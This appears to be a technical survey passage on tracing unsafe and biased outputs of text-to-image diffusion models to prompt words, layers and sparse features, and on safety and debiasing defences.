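Editing a prompt often changes the whole layout even when the seed stays the same, so each version needs to be tested on many seeds. With 100 seeds, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a word that accounts for 3 points. Even 100 seeds per version takes 2,100 images for a 20-word prompt, counting the original and one version with each word removed.

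There are also two ways to remove a word. Deleting it from the text makes the text encoder compute new vectors for the remaining words, so this tests whether it mattered that the user typed the word. Masking it after encoding blanks out the vector at that word's position and leaves the others unchanged, which tests only what that vector contributes.

*The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an early same-seed procedure for single images. It rewrites a concept as a weighted sum of tokens, then removes one token at a time and regenerates the image. If the old and new images are nearly identical by CLIP similarity, the token is removed permanently. The image depends on the tokens that remain, but the list can be arbitrary, because when two tokens are interchangeable, the procedure removes whichever it tests first and the other then looks essential.

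### When two words are harmful only together

Suppose, as an invented example, that a prompt contains two suspicious words. The share of unsafe images is 2% with neither word, 5% with either one alone, and 60% with both. Removing either word from the full prompt lowers the rate from 60% to 5%, so leave-one-out attributes 55 percentage points to each. These add up to 110 points, although the two words together raised the rate by only 58.

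Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. They add the words one at a time, record how much each one raises the rate, and average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of words. In the example, the first word to arrive raises the rate by 3 points and the second by 55. Each word comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets $(3+55)/2 = 29$ points, and the two scores add up to 58.

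The method requires Shapley scores to add up to the total effect and to give equal credit to words with interchangeable roles. Each word alone accounts for only 3 points. The other 52 appear only when both words are present, and no experiment could show that 26 belong to each word. The method also assumes that the prompt with both words removed is the right baseline, and that the unsafe rates of prompts with missing words are meaningful.

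Very different situations can produce the same Shapley value. Suppose that either word alone gives 60%, and both together also give 60%. Each word again gets 29 points, but its leave-one-out score is now zero because deleting it alone changes nothing. In the original example, deleting one word nearly solves the problem. Leave-one-out is therefore the better guide for someone who can change only one word. With just two words, it's best to report all four rates.

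The exact calculation needs every subset of the words, which means more than a million versions of a 20-word prompt. In practice, researchers sample orderings of the words or put the words into a few groups. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) keeps the calculation exact by scoring only two inputs to a vision-language model, the image and the text, but it explains the model's written answers, not generated pictures. *DiffusionPID* (2024) splits the influence of prompt concepts on a picture into unique, redundant and synergistic parts instead of giving each word a single score. It also applies this method to ethnic and gender bias.

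Harmful combinations of harmless words occur in practice too. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on about 20,000 prompts built around 51 pairs of concepts that are safe separately but unsafe together. The models that followed prompts most faithfully tended to produce the most unsafe pictures.

### Scoring words without generating pictures

Generating hundreds of images per word is far too slow for a safeguard that has to run on every request. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, replaced the images with a calculation on the text vectors. They encode a list of phrases for the unwanted content and make the resulting vectors the columns of a matrix $C$. All weighted sums of these columns form the unsafe subspace. For each token $i$, SAFREE averages the vectors of all the other tokens, written $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures how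 far this average lies from the subspace:

$$d_i = \big\lVert (I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\rVert, \qquad P_C = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

The matrix $P_C$ keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace, and $I-P_C$ keeps the part outside. If removing a token moves the rest of the prompt away from the subspace, that token was presumably bringing the prompt closer to it. SAFREE flags a token when its $d_i$ is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens.

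A two-dimensional example shows how this works and where it can go wrong. Suppose the horizontal axis is the unsafe subspace and a prompt has the token vectors (0, 2), (0, 2) and (3, 0). Removing the third token leaves an average of (0, 2), at distance 2 from the axis. Removing either of the others leaves an average of (1.5, 1), at distance 1, so SAFREE correctly flags the third token. But SAFREE would also flag the third token if its vector were (0, 0), with no unsafe content. The distances would be the same, because the score depends only on the vectors' components outside the subspace. This matters less if all the token vectors have similar lengths.

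SAFREE then removes the unsafe component from each flagged vector. The image network receives the edited vectors for a limited number of denoising steps, with more steps if the edit changed the prompt a lot. SAFREE also weakens some coarse patterns in the network's activations. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity with and without SAFREE. In every prompt set except I2P, researchers designed the prompts to defeat safeguards.

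| Prompt set | Unmodified | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 11.4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 28.2% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 58.5% |

On ordinary captions, SAFREE barely changed the CLIP score for how well pictures match their prompts, from 31.3 to 31.1. TIFA, a second measure based on questions about each picture, went from 0.803 to 0.790. The pictures still changed. The Fréchet inception distance between the outputs with and without SAFREE was 36, where 0 means no difference. This was roughly in the middle of the range for the defences that Yoon and colleagues compared.

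For attribution, a stripped-down variant is more informative than the full method because it only replaced the flagged tokens with an empty vector, which is close to a real removal test. Nudity fell from 98.7% to 43.0% on P4D and from 95.7% to 51.2% on MMA-Diffusion. The flagged tokens mattered, but about half of these prompts still produced nudity without them. The comparison also lacks a control that blanks out the same number of random tokens, so part of the drop may come simply from damaging the prompt.

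The method looks weaker on newer models. In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran SAFREE on five recent open-weight models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with prompts for sexual content, gore and copyrighted characters. It made 21% to 58% of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the model, and altered 3% to 10% of the harmless ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because the prompts and the automatic judge were different. A refined version, which edits each token by degrees instead of all or nothing, made 30% to 68% safe. It scores each token by replacing it in the text and encoding the prompt again. Wang and colleagues warn that this score doesn't directly measure how toxic the replaced token is, because encoding the prompt again also changes the other vectors.

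### Meaning doesn't stay with its word

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much one word's meaning spreads into the vectors of other words. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors of one or a few tokens, replaced the rest with the vectors of meaningless padding, and looked at the images the model generated. Most of their results come from a fast version of FLUX, with about a thousand prompts and a vision-language model as judge.

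One or two tokens usually contained the meaning of a whole expression. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector at "Gate" was enough to generate the bridge. Masking "Golden" would therefore probably change nothing, but this wouldn't show that the word had no influence, because the vector at "Gate" may already contain what "Golden" contributed.

Meaning also moved between separate expressions in 11% of the nearly 16,000 pairs tested. For "a pool by a table", the vector at "pool" alone produced a pool table. When "chair" replaced "table", it produced a swimming pool. Masking "table" after encoding therefore leaves the pool table in the vector at "pool", while deleting "table" from the text should remove it. The two kinds of leave-one-out can give opposite answers about the same word.

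Kaplan and colleagues show a similar effect with gender. "A businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway, while "a businessman on a runway" produced an airport runway. When they replaced the vector for "runway" with one encoded separately, the businesswoman also appeared at an airport. This is an example rather than a measured rate, but it traces the stereotype for this prompt to "runway", a word that has nothing to do with gender.

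The amount of mixing depends on the encoder. Kaplan and colleagues found that T5 spreads meaning over many tokens, whereas CLIP concentrates most of it in a single summary token. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this end-of-text token, which CLIP adds after the prompt, in *SafeGuider*. For every prompt they checked in Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, it gathered more attention from across the prompt than any other token. This is not very surprising, because CLIP reads from left to right and only the last token can take in all the others.

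The contents of its vector are better evidence. Qi and colleagues compared the vectors from harmless prompts with those from two kinds of adversarial prompts, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is 0 when they match. The distance was 0.50 for adversarial prompts in natural language and 0.99 for those containing optimised strings of symbols. They then trained a small classifier on this vector alone. It missed 5.5% of the sexual prompts in I2P, which were not in its training data, and wrongly flagged 0.15% to 0.70% of harmless prompts.

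The end-of-text vector therefore separates these sets of prompts very well, but some of the separation could reflect writing style rather than safety. The harmless examples in both training and testing were image captions, while I2P consists of prompts that people wrote for an image generator. Qi and colleagues also counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, although Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces inappropriate pictures from I2P prompts less than half the time. They report a similar pattern in T5, which is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' results, since the final token can contain a readable summary even if the picture depends mostly on other tokens.

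When SafeGuider's classifier flags a prompt, the program removes each token in turn, encodes the remaining text and records the new safety score. It then searches combinations of removals for a version that scores as safe and stays close to the original meaning. Because the search considers several tokens at once, it can find redundant causes that ordinary leave-one-out misses. With SafeGuider, NudeNet detected 83% fewer exposed body parts on the sexual prompts in I2P. The search adds about 12 seconds per prompt, far less time than generating images for every combination.

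### Nudity from prompts with no explicit word

Removal works best when a prompt contains an identifiable harmful word, and I2P prompts often don't. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated images from the 931 nudity-related prompts in I2P and concluded that many of these prompts elicit nudity through indirect stylistic cues, such as an artistic or mythological framing. *ForceForget* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found art-related keywords can lead Stable Diffusion to produce sexual content, and tests such prompts separately from explicit ones.

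There is little evidence of how common this is. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues base their interpretation on four example images, all of which look like classical paintings, and on the difficulty defences have with I2P. But only five of the ten defences they compared did worst on I2P. The other five include an image filter and three settings of Safe Latent Diffusion that did better on I2P than on any other prompt set. Nobody in these studies counted how many I2P prompts rely on style alone.

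If the reading is right, deleting one word at a time will tend to understate what the prompt contributes. Several words can evoke a mythological painting, so each could score near zero even if the style accounts for most of the nudity. A fairer test would delete all the style words together and compare that with deleting the same number of other words.

I2P's sexual prompts still produced unsafe pictures between 3% and 16% of the time on the five current models that Wang and colleagues tested. Deleting the style words might well lower those rates, but it couldn't explain why a model fills a mythological scene with nude figures when the prompt doesn't mention clothing.

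## Locating the layers that decide what the prompt leaves open

"A photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so there is no gender word to remove. Models tend to fill such gaps with stereotypes. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 prompts that don't mention gender and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five models. In the 2.3 million images they kept, women appeared mostly in caring roles and men in technical or physical work. Newer models are still biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that, on prompts about occupations, Stable Diffusion 3 was less biased on average than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but drew white people slightly more often.

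When a prompt asks for a doctor without specifying gender, something inside the model determines it. Researchers have used two methods from language-model research, activation patching and linear probes, to look for the layers responsible.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. Language-model researchers used it to find where a model stores facts, and Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. It takes three runs:

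1. In the clean run, the model receives an ordinary prompt, such as "a dog in the style of van gogh", and the program saves the activations of every layer at every denoising step.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "van gogh", and the picture loses the style.
3. In the restored run, the program repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones at every step. If the style comes back, that layer carries enough information to produce it.

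The effect of layer $l$ is the change in how well the picture matches the original caption $c$:

$$\mathrm{IE}(l) = \big|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{restored}}_l, c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big|$$

Basu, Zhao and colleagues repeated this for 70 layers of the U-Net and for each layer of the text encoder. In the U-Net, the layers that could restore an attribute were widely spread and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer, in which image positions attend to each other, restored artistic style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, a single location, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, restored all four. Earlier research on language models had instead traced facts to feed-forward layers (MLPs) in the middle of the network. Basu, Zhao and colleagues then rewrote one weight matrix at that location in the text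 encoder and removed artistic styles from the model in under a second. The same edit didn't work at other layers of the text encoder.

That result was specific to early versions of Stable Diffusion. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the same location in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but no equivalent in SDXL or DeepFloyd. SDXL combines two CLIP text encoders and DeepFloyd uses T5, so the single location may depend on a model using one CLIP model as its only text encoder. The U-Net results also changed, with only about 5% of SDXL's layers able to restore the picture and no layer in DeepFloyd having a strong effect.

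Basu, Rezaei and colleagues proposed a different test, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. In SDXL, changing the prompt at three of the 70 cross-attention layers was enough to remove a style. The 2023 study found little role for cross-attention, but it tested whether a restored layer could bring the style back by itself while the other layers still received the corrupted prompt. Swapping the prompt tests whether the style survives when the chosen layers receive no mention of it, so a layer can matter in this test even if it can't restore the style alone.

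Both tests need a prompt that names the attribute. An investigator could patch between "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", but this would trace how the model follows an instruction about gender. The model may use other layers when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

### Reading an unstated choice

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, avoided the problem by letting the model choose first. They generated about 3,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from neutral prompts, such as "photo of a person", and had an automatic classifier label each one, for example as a man or a woman. They had also saved the activations behind each picture, averaged over all image positions. For every layer and every denoising step, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations:

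$$\hat y = \mathrm{sign}\big(w_{l,t}^\top H_{l,t} + b_{l,t}\big)$$

Here $H_{l,t}$ is the averaged activation at layer $l$ and step $t$, and the probe learns the weights $w_{l,t}$ and the offset $b_{l,t}$. The same design would suit the many prompts that produce nudity from some seeds and not others, but Zaleska and colleagues studied only harmless attributes and social biases.

The gender probes were clearly more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and their accuracy peaked near the middle of the U-Net. They did badly in the early steps. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the initial noise contains weak, unrelated cues, perhaps for lipstick in one place and a hairstyle in another, and that self-attention combines them into one consistent person.

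That is a reasonable hypothesis, but one would expect a gap between the two kinds of layer even if neither did anything special about gender. For a given neutral prompt, the vectors that cross-attention mixes are the same in every picture, so only the attention weights can indicate whether a particular picture will show a man. A self-attention layer mixes vectors computed from the image itself, which differ from picture to picture, so it should be easier to read.

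### Steering the choice

A probe also supplies a direction for changing the picture. Zaleska and colleagues scaled each probe's weights to length 1 and added the result to the activations during generation:

$$H'_{l,t} = H_{l,t} + \alpha\,\frac{w_{l,t}}{\lVert w_{l,t}\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and its sign determines whether the picture shifts towards a man or a woman. They steered two to four of the self-attention layers whose probes were most accurate, starting after the first 15 steps. They changed only the prediction made with the prompt, so guidance amplified the shift.

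The table compares the results with the unmodified model and with DiffLens, an earlier method that steers sparse autoencoder features. The fairness discrepancy measures the distance from an even split, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the pictures with real portrait photographs. Lower is better for both. The last row gives each steered picture's similarity to its original, with a maximum of 1.

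| Measure | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness discrepancy, unmodified | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Fairness discrepancy, steered | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| Fairness discrepancy, DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| FID, unmodified | 120.1 | 120.1 | 120.1 |
| FID, steered | 122.1 | 114.9 | 116.9 |
| FID, DiffLens | 112.8 | 99.2 | 119.9 |
| Similarity to the original, steered | 0.850 | 0.920 | 0.910 |

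For gender, 0.564 means that about nine in ten pictures show the same gender, and 0.087 means a split of about 56 to 44. Image quality suffered little. FID, where lower is better, rose by 2 points for gender and fell for age and race, though a wider range of faces could lower FID by bringing the pictures closer to the reference photographs without improving any single picture. The match between pictures and prompts barely changed. DiffLens did better than this method on gender and age, and two other methods in the comparison did better on race, so the main argument for this method is its overall balance.

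For each batch of pictures, the program picked a group at random, with equal chances, and steered the whole batch towards it. This random choice produced the near-even split, so the split doesn't mean that steering removed the model's preference. The experiment shows that a few layers give reliable control over the gender, age and race in a picture.

Most other layers gave worse control. Steering the layers with the least accurate probes damaged the pictures, as did steering all layers at once. Zaleska and colleagues measured this in SDXL with the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Steering the best 20 of 70 self-attention layers towards Obama succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more. Some of the 51% might have shown Obama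 without steering, but the best 20 layers still had a clear advantage over the random ones.

They also compared steering after self-attention with steering after cross-attention in the same blocks of the U-Net, and fine-tuned each kind of layer separately. These are the fairness discrepancies:

| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
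| Steering self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked much better after self-attention than after cross-attention for all three attributes. Fine-tuning self-attention worked better for gender, but fine-tuning cross-attention worked better for age and race. This suggests that self-attention is not the only part of the model that determines these attributes. *DebFilter* (2026) describes another method, which reduces social bias in Stable Diffusion by adjusting cross-attention.

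Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the model chooses an attribute differently when the prompt leaves it open than when the prompt states it. They trained probes to tell whether activations came from "a photo of a person" or from an explicit prompt. On new pictures, where chance is 50%, the probes were 62% accurate for "a photo of a man", 71% for "a photo of a woman" and 89% for "a photo of a younger person". But the prompts in each pair send different vectors into every cross-attention layer, so their activations should differ even if the model handles gender identically.

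Steering is a more relevant test, and it showed little difference between gender directions learned from explicit prompts and those learned from neutral prompts. The fairness discrepancy was 0.087 with the explicit directions and 0.089 with the neutral ones. The explicit directions changed the pictures somewhat more, with a similarity to the originals of 0.850, compared with 0.883 for the neutral ones. The headline gender result appears to come from the explicit directions, since its figures match that run. Neutral prompts were therefore useful for finding the layers but probably not needed to find the direction.

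### Where the choice comes from

A probe can read information that the model never uses. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) makes this point about diffusion models that plan a car's route, and it applies equally to image models. Steering can also mislead, because pushing hard enough on a layer can force an outcome that the layer normally doesn't influence.

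Probing and patching the same layers is better than using either method alone. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of how gendered phrasing affects language models, found that probe accuracy peaked at layer 5 and that patching had its largest effects in layers 0 to 7. Zaleska and colleagues found a similar match between the layers where gender can be read and those where it can be steered. That match is good evidence that information about gender passes through these layers in a form that later layers use, but it doesn't show that the choice of gender originated there.

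The main alternative explanation is the initial noise. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the noise while keeping the prompt and the model's weights fixed. They first searched for noise that made a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" produce a person of a chosen race and gender. Then they adjusted the noise step by step to raise the picture's score from a reward model, a network that rates image quality or how well a picture fits its prompt. Of the people who had not looked white at the start, 76% looked white at the end with the reward model ImageReward and 89% with HPS, according to an automatic classifier.

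Noise also affected nudity. In a separate test with prompts that named the person's race and gender, Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised the noise for a third reward model, PickScore. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These experiments used fast models that generate a picture in a single step, and optimised noise may not resemble an ordinary random draw. Still, they show that changing the noise alone can alter both a person's apparent race and how sexualised the picture is.

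Ordinary noise seems to matter in the same way. *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes "minority regions" of the initial noise in Stable Diffusion and reduces bias by guiding the noise towards them, without retraining. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the prompt, the weights and the initial noise determine the doctor's gender before the first step. The probes' poor accuracy in the early steps means only that a simple classifier can't yet predict the outcome from averaged activations.

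Noise can explain why one image of a doctor shows a man and the next shows a woman. But if nine in ten random draws produce a man, that bias must come from how the text encoder and the image network turn noise and a prompt into a picture. Self-attention layers are part of that process, as are the components before and after them.

A stricter test would use two seeds that turn the same neutral prompt into a man and a woman, and copy activations from one run into the other. Copying a whole layer would also bring over the pose and background, so it would be better to copy only the part along the probe's direction. If the gender then switched, this would show that the layer's natural activations, and not just artificially altered ones, determine gender.

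### Stereotypes in diffusion transformers

Under joint attention, there are no separate self-attention and cross-attention layers to compare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, instead asked which whole layers of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 matter most. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race and generated both pictures from the same seed. Then they repeated the first generation while copying in one layer's output from the second. They copied only the image tokens, and only in the early part of generation, while the noise level $t$ was between 1.0 and 0.7. The score for layer $l$ was

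$$C(l) = 1 - \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x_l^{\text{patched}},\, x^{\text{second}}\big)$$

where LPIPS is a measure of how different two pictures look. A high score means that copying this one layer made the first picture look more like the second.

Layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 stood out in FLUX.1, as did layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues call them semantic binding hubs and use attention patterns to assign them roles. In their account, early hubs set up the rough structure, middle hubs bring in the stereotyped concept from the text, and late hubs spread it across the image. Layer 26 of FLUX.1 showed little attention activity, so they suppose that the feed-forward layers after it carry out the hub's role.

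The evidence for these roles is weaker than the evidence that the layers matter. LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer could score highly for changing the pose or lighting even if it has little to do with gender. The evidence for the middle hubs also comes from prompts that contain the attribute word, whereas a prompt like "a photo of a doctor" has no such word for image tokens to attend to. Chen and colleagues multiplied how strongly image tokens attended to the attribute word by the length of its value vector, and the product peaked at layer 18 in FLUX.1.

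Some of the hubs may be important for everything. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3.5, a close relative of Stable Diffusion 3, in much finer detail. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the image network's activations, then used its answers to score 1,375 components by how much each affected an attribute. They estimated these effects from gradients, a shortcut known as attribution patching, to avoid a separate run for every component.

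They then checked the scores by actually swapping components between pairs of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door". Swapping the four highest-scoring components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, and swapping the top 32 did so in 86%, compared with 13% for 32 random components. Feed-forward layers in the first few blocks, especially block 0, scored highly for every attribute they examined in detail, while the other top components varied by attribute. Layers 0 and 1 are two of the hubs in Stable Diffusion 3, so their high scores may reflect this general importance. Yamamoto and colleagues didn't test any social attributes.

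Their language model could also answer questions about details the prompt had left open, generally more accurately at later steps. Its accuracy on details the prompt had specified stayed about the same. Clothing and hair, which people often use to judge gender, were among the details that became much easier to read at later steps. Yamamoto and colleagues caution that a wrong answer at an early step doesn't prove the information is absent, which is also a reason not to read too much into the weak early probes in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

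#### A possible feedback loop

Joint attention lets the image influence the text vectors, so a stereotype in the image could reinforce itself. Chen and colleagues tested for this in Stable Diffusion 3 by running each occupation with no attribute, with the stereotyped attribute and with the opposite one, all from the same seed. The text vectors for the neutral prompt quickly moved closer to those for the stereotyped prompt and stayed there. They attribute this to feedback from the partly formed image. When they later steered only the image tokens away from the stereotype, the text vectors shifted away from it too.

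The image can therefore influence the text vectors. It's less clear that this influence causes much of the bias, since the vector for an occupation may already encode a stereotype when it leaves the text encoder. A direct test would be to block text tokens from attending to image tokens and check whether the bias shrinks.

#### Steering the hubs

Chen and colleagues used these results to build FairFlow, a debiasing method that learns a steering vector for each hub and adds it to the image tokens in the same early part of generation. They tested it on 100 occupations, using a score from 0 (every picture shows the same group) to 1 (an even split). In FLUX.1, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.600 for gender and from 0.164 to 0.489 for race, with little change in image quality. The gender scores correspond to a drop from about 96% of pictures showing one gender to about 70%.

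FairFlow's score is probably a little too low, because each occupation contributed only six pictures. If Chen and colleagues calculated the score separately for each occupation, even a generator that picked each person's gender by a fair coin toss would average only about 0.69.

Their comparison with random layers is the best test of whether the hubs are special. These are the scores for Stable Diffusion 3:

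| Layers steered | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Hubs | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

The hubs did best each time, but random layers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement, so the ability to change gender or race appears to be spread over much of the network. The choice of steering direction mattered even more than the choice of layer. When Chen and colleagues used the plain difference between the two prompts' activations as the steering vector, the gender score was 0.090, no better than without steering. A failed attempt to steer a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer doesn't matter.

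Interventions have also succeeded at different times during generation. FairFlow intervened early, whereas Zaleska and colleagues waited until after step 15 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Zaleska and colleagues also steered FLUX, using ten layers that they chose by testing different blocks. Steering towards women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering towards men raised theirs from 39% to 95%. Chen and colleagues needed only four layers to shift the gender balance in FLUX.1, so layers chosen in different ways can control the same attribute.

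## Sparse features that detect unsafe and biased content

A probe can show that a layer contains information about a doctor's gender, but it finds only what its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a beard, a weapon or bare skin.

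### Why single neurons mix concepts

The simplest way to find a concept in a model is to look for a single neuron (one number in an activation vector) that responds to it. This often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent far more concepts than a layer has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron. These directions overlap, but they interfere little with each other when only a few concepts are present at once.

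Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent horses, blood and beards. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for horses, (−0.5, 0.87) for blood and (−0.5, −0.87) for beards. Blood and beards have the same effect on the first neuron, and the second neuron is positive for blood and negative for beards, so neither neuron stands for a single concept.

The concepts can still be recovered by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and setting negative results to zero. A horse alone gives 1, 0 and 0. A horse with blood gives about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both are detectable at half strength. If all three concepts appear at full strength, they cancel out and the activation is zero. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, which an SAE also assumes in order to find the directions.

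### How a sparse autoencoder works

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with this design:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector and $b$ is a learned offset. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a strength for every feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The result, $z$, is a long list with at most $k$ entries that aren't zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies these directions by their strengths and adds them up to get $\hat x$, an approximation of $x$. Training minimises the loss

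$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, trains long-inactive features to help with the reconstruction, since much of the dictionary might otherwise go unused. Neither term refers to concepts. The hope is that an SAE limited to a few directions at a time will learn ones that people can recognise.

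In an image model, one data point for an SAE is the activation at one spatial position and one denoising step, much as it is the activation at one token in a language model. The layers that Cywiński and Deja chose have 16 × 16 positions with a vector of 1,280 numbers at each, so a picture generated in 50 steps provides 16 × 16 × 50 = 12,800 data points. Their SAE receives each vector without its position or step number, so a feature won't necessarily keep the same meaning from one step to the next.

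Each position has its own feature strengths, so a feature's strengths can also be shown as a heatmap. Cywiński and Deja found features that were active on a butterfly wherever it appeared, and others that were active on a brick pattern but not on the object in front of it. A property that involves several parts of a picture, such as one person threatening another, is harder to capture. It can appear as a single feature only if earlier layers have gathered the relevant information at one position.

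### Matching features to a concept

An SAE's features have numbers but no names. To find the ones that match a concept $c$, Cywiński and Deja compared activations from images that contain the concept, $\mathcal{D}_c$, with activations from images that don't, $\mathcal{D}_{\neg c}$. The score of feature $i$ at step $t$ is

$$r_i(\mathcal{D}_c) - r_i(\mathcal{D}_{\neg c}), \qquad \text{with} \quad r_i(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{m_i(\mathcal{D})}{\delta + \sum_j m_j(\mathcal{D})}$$

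where $m_i(\mathcal{D})$ is the feature's average strength at that step over a set of images $\mathcal{D}$, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is the feature's share of all activation on images with the concept, minus its share on images without it. Suppose the average strengths of all features add up to 20 units on both sets of images. A feature that averages 3 units on images with blood and 0.2 on the others has shares of 0.15 and 0.01, so its score is 0.14.

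Using shares favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 0.1 units on images with blood and is never active on the others is a very specific sign of blood, but it scores only 0.005. A feature that averages 6 units with blood and 5 without it scores 0.05, ten times as much, although it is active almost everywhere. The scores also depend on the comparison images. If the bloody images show people and the others show landscapes, features for faces will score highly for blood.

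Most features scored near zero for every concept. For 20 kinds of object, Cywiński and Deja selected an average of 1.9 features per object, then tested whether a simple classifier could recognise the object from those features. The classifier was highly accurate at most steps, but classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than chance. Beating chance is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a particular concept, and a fair test has to compare the selected features with random ones. The test was also favourable because the benchmark's developers had fine-tuned the model on these same objects.

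For unsafe content, *D-Scope* (2026) reports a single feature in a diffusion transformer that ranks a nude image above a non-nude one 98% of the time, measured on 118 images not used to choose the feature. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses SAE features to check whether models still represent concepts, including nudity, after attempts to erase them. Detection can also work without choosing a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) applies an SAE to the text encoder and flags a prompt if the SAE reconstructs the prompt's vectors with an error below a set threshold.

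A feature that detects nudity well may not be what causes the model to draw it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that SAE features reliably detect and locate objects, but that changing those features often damages the image.

### Naming features automatically

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect one by one. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) automated the naming of features for FLUX.1. They used its fast version, Schnell, and trained most of their SAEs on images it generated in a single step. Their main dictionary covers layer 18, about halfway through the model by parameter count, and has 64,000 features, with 64 active at a time.

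The first SAEs trained on FLUX.1's activations left more than 99% of their features permanently inactive. Most of the variation in these activations lies along a few dozen directions, so an SAE could explain over 60% of the variance with very few active features. Reconstruction quality alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an SAE has captured. Rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in every direction reduced the share of inactive features to below 30%.

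To name a feature, Shabalin and colleagues gave the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash the images that activated the feature most strongly, with the active areas painted blue, and had the model describe what the images had in common. The model then scored the description against one image at a time, from 0 to 1. The researchers published histograms of these scores but no averages. SAE features generally scored higher than single neurons from the feed-forward layers, although a few neurons scored extremely well. This fits the idea that most neurons, but not all, mix concepts.

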